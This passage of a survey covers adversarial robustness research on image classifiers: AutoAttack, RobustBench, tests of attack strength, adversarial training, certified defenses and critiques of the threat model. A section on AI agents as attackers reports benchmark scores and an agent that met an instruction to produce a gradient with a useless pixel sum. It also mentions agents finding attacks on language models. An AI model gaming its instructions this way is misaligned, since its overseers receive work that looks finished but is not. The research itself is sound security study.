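The variety matters because each attack can fail badly on some models. Croce and Hein's comparison lists a claimed accuracy of 31.4% for one of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, a network that Pang and colleagues trained with a new loss function. Its accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack and 35.82% under Square Attack, but 0% under both the second attack and FAB. On handwritten digits, Square Attack was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine models.

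Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models without random components, from recent conference papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that required far more computation. These results suggest many authors could have found serious errors in their own papers by running a standard program.

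Croce and Hein do not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They want it to be the minimal test for any new defense.

### RobustBench

A standard attack also made it possible to rank defenses. Earlier competitions at NeurIPS, in 2017 and 2018, had deadlines, so they could compare only the defenses available at the time. The website RobustML collected claims about defenses and attacks on them, but depended entirely on volunteers to test the claims. According to Croce and colleagues, who launched RobustBench in 2020, volunteers did this too rarely to keep the site up to date. This fits the evidence that researchers got little credit for breaking a single defense.

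RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model it verifies, so an entry gets a basic test even if no outsider examines it. Under the rules published in 2021, submitters must have a public paper describing the method and share the trained model with the organizers, who then test it themselves. The organizers may temporarily list results for a model that its authors have tested with AutoAttack but not yet shared. They mark these entries "unverified" and can remove them later.

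The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when classifying a picture, and models that run an optimization search for each prediction. These exclusions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argue that such features usually make a model harder to attack without making it much more robust, and that no standard test handles them reliably. They admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules if better tests appear. Until then, an excluded defense might be excellent, but researchers would have to show that some other way.

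AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that meet the benchmark's rules, so RobustBench flags a result that may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. When Croce and colleagues described the system, only one entry had this flag, a k-WTA network with a claimed accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack had reduced it to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%.

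RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit results from their own attacks. Each entry lists the model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, all trained with versions of adversarial training, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 points. AutoAttack seems to work well against this family of defenses, although the small differences could also mean that few people had tried very different attacks.

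### The case against a fixed test

By 2021, AutoAttack dominated most evaluations in the recent literature, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* A widely used test is easy to overfit, even by accident. If a team trains twenty versions of a defense and publishes the one that scores highest under AutoAttack, that version's advantage may come partly from real robustness and partly from a quirk that happens to defeat AutoAttack. The more versions the team tries, the more likely it is to find such a quirk. The warning flag helps only if Square Attack still works, so a defense that stopped all four attacks would not trigger it.

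Croce and colleagues recognize the danger and give it as a reason for inviting adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of their targets. The k-WTA results support this claim. AutoAttack reduced one k-WTA network's accuracy to 18.50%, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed after studying the defense reduced a k-WTA network's accuracy to 0.16%. The two teams may not have tested the same network, but a gap this large is probably due to the attacks.

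Results on ME-Net, the defense that deletes and reconstructs pixels, however, suggest that a general program can match experts on some defenses. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomized defenses in general by averaging 20 gradients at each step. This version reduced the accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training to 26.3%, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand reduced it to 32%. The two teams used different test samples and perhaps different models, so these figures don't show that AutoAttack was stronger.

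The two positions are compatible if AutoAttack serves only as a minimum test. Skilled attackers save a great deal of time by not studying defenses that fail it, but each defense that passes still needs an attack designed for it. Reviewers may wrongly treat a good AutoAttack score as a complete evaluation, just as they earlier accepted weak adaptive attacks.

### Testing the attack instead of the defense

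A reviewer who suspects that a defense was poorly evaluated usually has to break the defense to prove it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) argue that this asks too much of critics. They compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing out an error in one step, without showing that the theorem is false.

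Their "binarization test" looks for such an error by planting adversarial examples that a competent attack should find. It works on one picture at a time:

1. The tester keeps the whole defended network except its last layer.
2. The tester makes two sets of randomly altered copies of the picture. Copies in the first set stay well inside the budget, and copies in the second lie exactly at its limit. With a budget of 8/255, the first set might contain changes of up to 4/255 and the second changes that reach 8/255.
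3. The tester trains a new last layer to tell the two sets apart, and skips the picture if the layer can't do this perfectly.
4. The tester runs the authors' original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered picture.

The original picture belongs to the first set, so every copy in the second set is an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it was too weak to support a claim that the original network has none. The tester also tries about as many random guesses as the attack made queries. If guessing succeeds often, the test was too easy to be informative.

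Detectors need two versions of the test, one where the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts and one where it must find a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, a different set from the thirteen in the 2020 study. For eleven of them, the original attacks failed the test, while stronger attacks that broke the defenses passed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. No one had published a break of the other two until Zimmermann and colleagues examined them, found serious problems in their evaluations, and broke them as well.

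Neither passing nor failing the test proves how strong a defense is. An attack might find the planted examples and still miss better-hidden ones in the real network. Defenses with unusual designs may also need their own version of the test, which requires some of the skilled work the test was meant to save. The test's main advantage is that authors can run it before publication and reviewers can ask for the result. The 2019 guide had already suggested trying new attacks on deliberately weakened models, but only as a special-case item near the end of the checklist.

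### AI agents as attackers

When Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, automation meant a fixed program such as AutoAttack. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code and decide what to try next, can instead design a new attack for each defense. *AutoAdvExBench*, a preprint from March 2025, measures how well agents do this.

The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 textbook-style versions from the self-study course by Carlini and Kurakin. For each defense, an agent gets the code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures within the budget. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered pictures. A program can check this, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

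In the abstract of the paper's conference version, published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues also report higher scores from a newer model and from a combination of agents. All the named models are from Anthropic.

| Attacker | Textbook-style defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2025) | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2025) | 54% | 21% |
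| Claude Opus 4 (July 2025) | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents (July 2025) | 87% | 37% |

The 13% figure is slightly uncertain because the preprint reports six successes in one place and nine in another. With either count, the same agent did far better on textbook-style exercises than on research code, so its scores on the exercises greatly overstated what it could do in practice.

Much of the difficulty came from software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on research code in March, got only 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the form needed for an attack. It obtained gradients from 22, got a one-step attack to work on 13, and got a full attack to work on 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Human attackers had a similar problem in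 2018, when Athalye and colleagues spent most of their time rebuilding defenses.

The other failures are more relevant to the dispute over automation. When a defense hid its gradients, the agents could follow a useless gradient but never worked out how to fix it. In one case, an agent replaced a step that had no gradient with one that added up the pixel values. This satisfied the instruction to produce a gradient but did not help find an adversarial example. Giving the agents a published paper that had already broken the defense did not help much either. In March 2025, the agents could not work out why an attack had failed and change it accordingly, a skill that Tramèr and colleagues considered essential.

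A perfect score may also be impossible. The collection includes at least one form of adversarial training, and some of these defenses are too robust for any known attack to count as a success. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, classifies 87.14% of unaltered pictures correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack, slightly more than half its original accuracy. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a success on the benchmark does not definitively break the original defense, since they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them.

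These early figures come from models that have long since been replaced. The best score on research code rose from 21% to 37% within four months, although part of that gain came from combining agents. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had discovered algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models.

The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is still true of a fixed list of attacks, but no longer of all software. Even in March 2025, an attempt to break one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, researchers could test hundreds of defenses that no human attacker has had a reason to examine, although a failed attempt would not show that a defense was robust.

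## Defenses that withstood attack

Only two of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed accuracy when outsiders attacked them. Adversarial training still dominates the public rankings eight years later. Defenses with a mathematical proof of robustness have also held up, but they are less accurate, or they cover smaller or different kinds of changes to the input.

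### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Early versions used a one-step attack, and attackers got past them by taking more steps. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent and wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$
\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]
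$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change δ that raises the loss *L* most for a picture *x* with label *y*. The minimum outside is the defender's problem, which is to find weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Training alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of labeled pictures and move each one to a random point within the budget.
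2. Run several steps of projected gradient descent against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

The attack makes training slow because each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usual ten-step version takes about nine times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be much larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures, apparently because the boundaries between classes become more complicated.

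Adversarial training comes with no proof of robustness, because projected gradient descent, the search in step 2, can miss the worst permitted change. If it always found that change, a low training loss would guarantee that no attack within the budget could succeed on the training pictures. Without a proof, Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, and they published their networks and challenged others to attack them. They wrote in 2017 that secure neural networks were "within reach".

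When Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network the following year with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), its accuracy was 47%, slightly higher than under its builders' own attack. They noted that the original paper had tested for every warning sign on their list. The network's gradients are usable, so the attacks find adversarial examples, though not for every picture.

Athalye and colleagues had two reservations about adversarial training. Earlier researchers had found it hard to apply to ImageNet, and training against one measure of distance gives only limited protection under another. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes similar objections, saying that adversarial training scales poorly with model size and does not transfer across threat models, and adds that it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

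### Robust accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The main increases in accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are below. Each figure is the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for that model, and all the networks are variants of the same basic design.

| Entry dated | Robust accuracy | Layers | Pictures added to the standard training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 44.04% | 34 | None |
| ICML 2019 | 54.92% | 28 | Real pictures, used for pre-training |
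| NeurIPS 2019 | 59.53% | 28 | Real pictures without labels |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 70 | Real pictures |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 70 | Real pictures |
| ICML 2023 | 70.69% | 70 | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| BMVC 2023 | 71.07% | 70 | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| ICML 2024 | 73.71% | 94 | 300 million synthetic pictures |

Better training methods account for part of the early gain. A 2019 entry with the same 34-layer design as the 2018 network reached 53.08% without extra images by using a loss that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness.

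After that, data mattered most. In the October 2020 paper, a 70-layer network reached 65.87% accuracy when trained with extra images and 57.14% without them. A 28-layer network trained with the extra images scored 62.76%, so the extra data added almost nine points and the extra layers about three. Researchers then found that they could generate the extra images. By late 2021, an 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images scored 58.50%, slightly more than the 70-layer network trained without extra images.

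Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose as well, from 87.14% for the 2018 network to 93.68% for the current leader, but it is still well short of an undefended classifier's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 98 robust models in this ranking with undefended models, meaning those trained without attacks. The robust models trailed the best undefended classifier, which scored 99.5%, by 12 points on average, and trailed undefended networks of the same or a similar design by 7.6 points. The current leader makes about twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best undefended classifier.

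### Additions that did not help

Several teams have tried to improve adversarially trained networks by adding a component. One such component, MeanSparse, removes small variations around a feature's average value. Another is a block based on differential equations. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking shows results from a stronger attack than AutoAttack.

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, strongest attack |
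|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All four additions appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under further attacks each modified network ended up slightly less robust than the original. This doesn't prove that the additions did harm, since attackers may have worked harder on the modified networks than on the originals. The attack on MeanSparse used BPDA, which was six years old by then. For the differential-equation block, adding adversarial examples made for the original network was enough to remove the apparent gain.

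The 75.28% figure is still in use. Bunzel, who ranks models by their AutoAttack scores, names the first of these MeanSparse models as the most robust on CIFAR-10. By the lower figure, that model ranks second, behind the network it was built from.

### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues produced the current leader while trying to find out why a problem as small as CIFAR-10 was still unsolved. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted a formula for the loss that each combination would reach:

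$$
L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E
$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Larger networks shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training pictures. Lower-quality synthetic pictures make *B* and *E* larger.

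According to the formula, the previous record holder had too many weights for the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network less than a third as large on more pictures, with the same amount of computation. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. They then used more computation and reached 73.71%.

The same formula predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. The paper's best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. A prediction that far outside the data could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the error would have to be very large before scaling alone looked practical.

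To find out why accuracy should have a ceiling below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. The people were about 25% less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. If they had labeled the other 7,371 correctly, their average score on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

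The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label no longer clearly fitted. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. An attack on a robust network sometimes succeeds by turning a picture of a horse into a recognizable picture of a frog. Fort also observed this in his ensemble defense. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

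Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network, not them. Bartoldson and colleagues say that the 90.46% does not represent how people would do if attacked directly. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The invalid pictures are better evidence, since anyone can look at them. They show that 8/255 is too generous a budget for some pictures of this size, so a perfect score would require the network to give labels that people would reject.

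### Has progress stopped?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about mid-2024, Carlini shows a plot of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack. Progress up to 2020 had made him optimistic, because a straight line through it would have reached roughly 90% by the time of the talk, but he says that progress plateaued instead.

That was an exaggeration in 2024. The best entry from 2019 has 59.53% accuracy under attack and the 2024 leader has 73.71%, so the share of pictures that an attacker could make the model misclassify fell from about 40% to 26%. But progress had slowed. The record rose by six or seven points a year between the first paper by Mądry and colleagues and October 2020, and by about two points a year from then until spring 2024. Most of the later gains came from more data and computing power, and nobody had found a new kind of defense that did better.

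Current figures support Carlini better than the figures he had. In April 2026, RobustBench listed no CIFAR-10 model from after 2024, and Bunzel was still using the same 98 models in July. The model with the CIFAR-100 record, 42.66%, is from 2023.

Teams may have kept improving their models after they stopped submitting them to RobustBench. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a different design, which RobustBench did not list. That result required a larger network and 10,000 passes through the training data. A smaller network trained for 2,000 passes scored 71.31%. If the top result holds up against attackers who study the model, the record has risen by little more than one percentage point since 2024. That is close to a plateau, although if the realistic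 maximum is about 90%, there is less room for improvement than the gap to 100% suggests.

### Randomized smoothing

One way to prove that a certified defense holds is to track the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. If a pixel's red value may lie anywhere from 112 to 128, the method calculates the range of every number that depends on it, and certifies the picture if no combination of values in those ranges could change the label. The ranges tend to grow at each layer, so the method often fails to certify pictures that are safe, and it works poorly on large networks.

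Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a certified defense, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, has an ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the classifier gives the top label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, and the noise has standard deviation σ. No change smaller than *R* can then alter the answer:

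$$
R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)
$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This radius uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a radius of 0.64 lets an attacker change one of the 3,072 numbers by 163 out of 255, or all of them by almost 3 each. Changing them all by 8, as the usual budget permits, would give a distance of 1.74, well outside the certificate.

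The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed probabilities. If there are only two classes, that classifier turns out to have a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the picture a distance *d* toward the boundary lowers the probability of the top label from $p_A$ to

$$
\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).
$$

In the example, a change of 0.5 lowers the label's probability from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority, so the label stays the same. A change of 0.7 could lower it to 45%. Any other classifier with the same initial probabilities would keep the label's probability at least as high after the same change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

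A defender can't calculate those probabilities exactly for a neural network and has to estimate them from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which adjusts the amount of noise to each picture, runs the network on 10,000 noisy copies per certificate and allows a 0.1% chance of error. If 9,000 of the copies get the top label, the defender must allow for sampling error, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.64 to about 0.61.

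### What the certificates are worth

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. The first results were modest, with Cohen and colleagues reaching 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognize, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at the smallest radius to 44% at the largest.

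Recent figures depend heavily on the measure of distance.

- Under the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255, the only model on RobustBench listed with a provable accuracy has 32.24%. AutoAttack leaves it with 32.64%, so the proof misses almost nothing. The model is simply weak, with 44.73% accuracy on unaltered pictures.
- Under the ℓ2 norm, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.75 and 1.00. Its improvements to an existing method are 2.7% and 3.8%.
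- Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% at a radius of 0.5, up from 69.8%. At a radius of 3.0 it reports 76.1%, up from 29.2%.

The ℓ1 figures need some caution. The method is fast because it replaces the network with a linear approximation near each picture, so a skeptic would want to see that the proof accounts for the approximation error. Results like this 47-point jump have also often turned out to be mistakes in this field.

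Critics test adversarial training by searching for altered pictures that fool the model. That search cannot succeed within the radius of a correct certificate, however clever the attack. It also doesn't matter whether the model has useful gradients, because the theorem by Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the underlying classifier. To challenge a certified defense, a critic has to find an error in the proof, the sampling or the code, or argue that the certificate covers the wrong thing.

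Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, take the last approach. They point out that a certificate does not show that the label is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label would receive a certificate for every input. Adversarial examples can also receive certificates, and the guarantee usually does not cover changes such as rotating the picture. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so they recommend showing them only to trusted users.

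This doesn't affect certified accuracy on a test set, where the correct labels are known and wrong answers don't count, but it matters once a system is in use. Even then, a certificate on an altered picture shows that no change smaller than the radius flipped the label. An attacker can therefore get a certificate for a wrong label only by making a larger change or by starting with a picture that the model already got wrong. Cullen and colleagues are right that users may expect more than this from the word "certified".

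### What researchers learned along the way

Work on defenses also produced theories of why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas and colleagues argued that a tiny change can reverse real patterns that help a network predict the label. In their best-known experiment, they slightly altered each training picture so that a network would mistake it for another class, then relabeled it with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a second network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary test pictures, so the small changes must have carried information about the classes.

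*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a competing explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric one. They estimated the number of independent directions in which pictures can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real pictures of a class varied in only 10 to 20. If the pictures that the network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space of pictures, every picture of a truck is close to one of them.

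Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had fewer such directions, although even the best had far more than real pictures do. The correlation doesn't show that one causes the other, since adversarial training could reduce both the number of directions and the number of successful attacks. They could look for the correlation only because they had robustness scores they could trust, unlike those being published in 2018.

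Robust networks have also been useful where no attack is expected. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks often did better than ordinary ones as a starting point for learning a new task, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself.

### How much credit the breaks deserve

Breaking published defenses did not produce the methods that withstood attack. Mądry and colleagues published their version of adversarial training before the 2018 re-evaluation and had tested it properly without help from outside attackers. Most of the later improvement in robustness came from larger networks, more computing power and image generators, which other people had developed for unrelated reasons.

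If researchers had not broken other defenses, it would have been hard to tell that adversarial training was the method to build on. In early 2018, its published accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 46%, looked mediocre beside the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues then cut the 80% to 30%.

The RobustBench rankings since then are weaker evidence of the breaks' influence than they seem. Adversarial training dominates the leaderboard partly because its rules exclude several other kinds of defense. The breaks' influence on certified defenses is easier to document. Cohen and colleagues write that researchers turned to proofs because earlier defenses were repeatedly broken, and describe that work as an attempt to escape a "cat-and-mouse game".

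Some of the researchers who built these defenses were also attackers. Mądry helped break the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study. Carlini led the 2023 work on diffusion-denoised smoothing, which uses an image generator to remove the added noise before classifying the picture. Both 2025 smoothing papers build on this method. Attackers had already broken defenses that used generators to clean up pictures, but Carlini and his co-authors put a similar cleaning step inside a smoothed classifier, where the guarantee holds whether or not an attacker can find a gradient through that step.

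## What the attack-and-defense cycle cost

Researchers learned from the breaks which defenses to trust, but not whether anyone needed them. Critics, including some leading figures in the field, argue that the cycle kept researchers working on an artificial problem, took a great deal of work and had little effect on real systems.

### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* which real attackers have to keep their changes too small to notice. The team included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped create the one-step attack. They found that well over fifty papers on defenses assumed the same kind of attacker, who receives a random picture and may alter it only within a small limit. They then grouped attackers by what limits them and looked for a real product or service that fitted each group.

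| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the original | None that they found compelling |
| The input must keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | Getting a banned person past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| The input must carry a payload | Sending spam, or malware that still runs |
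| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match know it is pirated and don't mind if the picture looks odd, so pirates crop the video or film a television screen. Spammers and malware authors don't start from a random example, since they can write whatever they like as long as it delivers the advertisement or does the damage.

Papers on defenses often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also fall over in the wind, so cars have to handle missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues raise similar objections to license plates altered to evade traffic cameras, since covering the plate with mud would also work,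 and to checks altered so that a bank's machine misreads them, since ordinary forgery also fools human tellers.

The usual measures of distance are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many of the pixel values by far more than 8. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to real vision systems.

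### Whether a defense can make things worse

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets an unaltered picture wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gets 87.14% of these right, compared with 94.78% for a standard undefended network. Someone submitting random pictures would need about 8 on average to find an error in the first network and about 19 in the second. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defense that makes more errors on unaltered pictures should be assumed to make a system less secure.

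Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper includes his dissent. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a defense loses *d* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains *r* points on attacked ones, it makes fewer errors overall when attackers supply a share *p* of the inputs such that

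$$
p > \frac{d}{d+r}.
$$

Mądry and colleagues' network loses 7.64 points of accuracy on unattacked pictures and gains 44.04 on attacked ones, so attackers would have to supply about 15% of the pictures to justify using it. For the 2024 leader on RobustBench, compared with the best undefended classifier, the figure is about 7%. Both calculations assume that all errors are equally serious, that an undefended network fails on every attacked picture, and that attackers stay within the perturbation limit. A spam filter could easily receive that share of hostile inputs, but a photo album probably wouldn't.

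### A necessary condition, or a toy problem

Defenders of the small-change rules reply that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. The argument holds if small changes preserve a picture's content, because a model that withstands every content-preserving change must then withstand the small ones too. Gilmer and colleagues accept that undetectable changes preserve content. However, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks at 8/255 change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows.

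A fully robust model must withstand small changes to its input, but a secure system doesn't need a model that can. For example, a social media site can ban users the first time they upload a prohibited picture and let other users report what the classifier misses. Its classifier might be worth using even if it has no robustness to small changes.

The rules can also be defended as a simplified problem to start from. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 this had not happened. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained, and that had withstood many attacks within the size of change it was trained to resist. When they changed the background without limit but left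 the digit clearly readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at random across the picture also caused errors, after a median of six tries. Nobody had trained the network to resist such changes, so these failures are unsurprising, but they show how little the toy solution covered.

Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer's blog post about the paper, compares the field to someone looking for a lost key only under a streetlight. Researchers, he writes, prove that the key isn't there, and then someone finds it just outside the lit area. The comparison fits the background attack but not the breaks. Carlini, Athalye, Wagner and others defeated most defenses within the budget the defenders had chosen, so researchers had not searched properly even under the streetlight, and the toy problem was much harder than it looked.

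The breaking norm probably helped keep researchers on the narrow problem, though it did not create that problem, which dates from 2013 and 2014. An outsider who fools a model claimed to be robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255 can show that the attack stayed within that limit by subtracting one picture from the other. Refuting a claim about disguises that look unsuspicious would require arguing about what a guard would notice, so more realistic rules would have made breaks less decisive. Gilmer and colleagues recognize that measurable rules make follow-up research easier. They suggest testing models on kinds of change left out of training, such as new rotations or backgrounds, but concede that this would be unlikely to stop an intelligent attacker.

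### What attackers do in practice

In July 2022, a seminar on machine learning security opened with the results of a survey of practitioners. When asked about defending against attacks on machine learning, they had mostly replied "Why do so?" Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues recall in the slides for a conference talk, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), that people from industry at the seminar kept saying that "real attackers guess".

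Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested that remark in the paper behind the talk. The team included researchers at Meta, the security company Norton and several universities. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses image classifiers to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring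 its logo (23), cropping the picture (20), or leaving out the name or logo. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

The researchers say they cannot rule out that some of the 100 pages came from a gradient attack. A larger limitation is that they looked only at pages that had made the detector unsure. A successful gradient attack can make a model confident and wrong, as when a classifier was 99% sure a cat was guacamole. The analysts would never have seen a page that fooled the detector this way. The study shows that simple tricks often work, which gives attackers little reason to use more elaborate ones, but it could easily have missed the best attacks.

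Two further case studies show why gradients may be of little use. Facebook's defense against spam has four layers, which look for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and finally prohibited content. The image classifiers that researchers typically attack are in the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and sending thousands of test pictures would set off the first.

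The other case was a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors' behavior, a standard research technique that needs many queries. When they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. Research papers usually measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, a count that would leave out most of the work these people did.

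Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five ran experiments on a real system. Papers at machine learning conferences were probably even further from practice, since security conferences might be expected to stay closer to it.

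### What practitioners report

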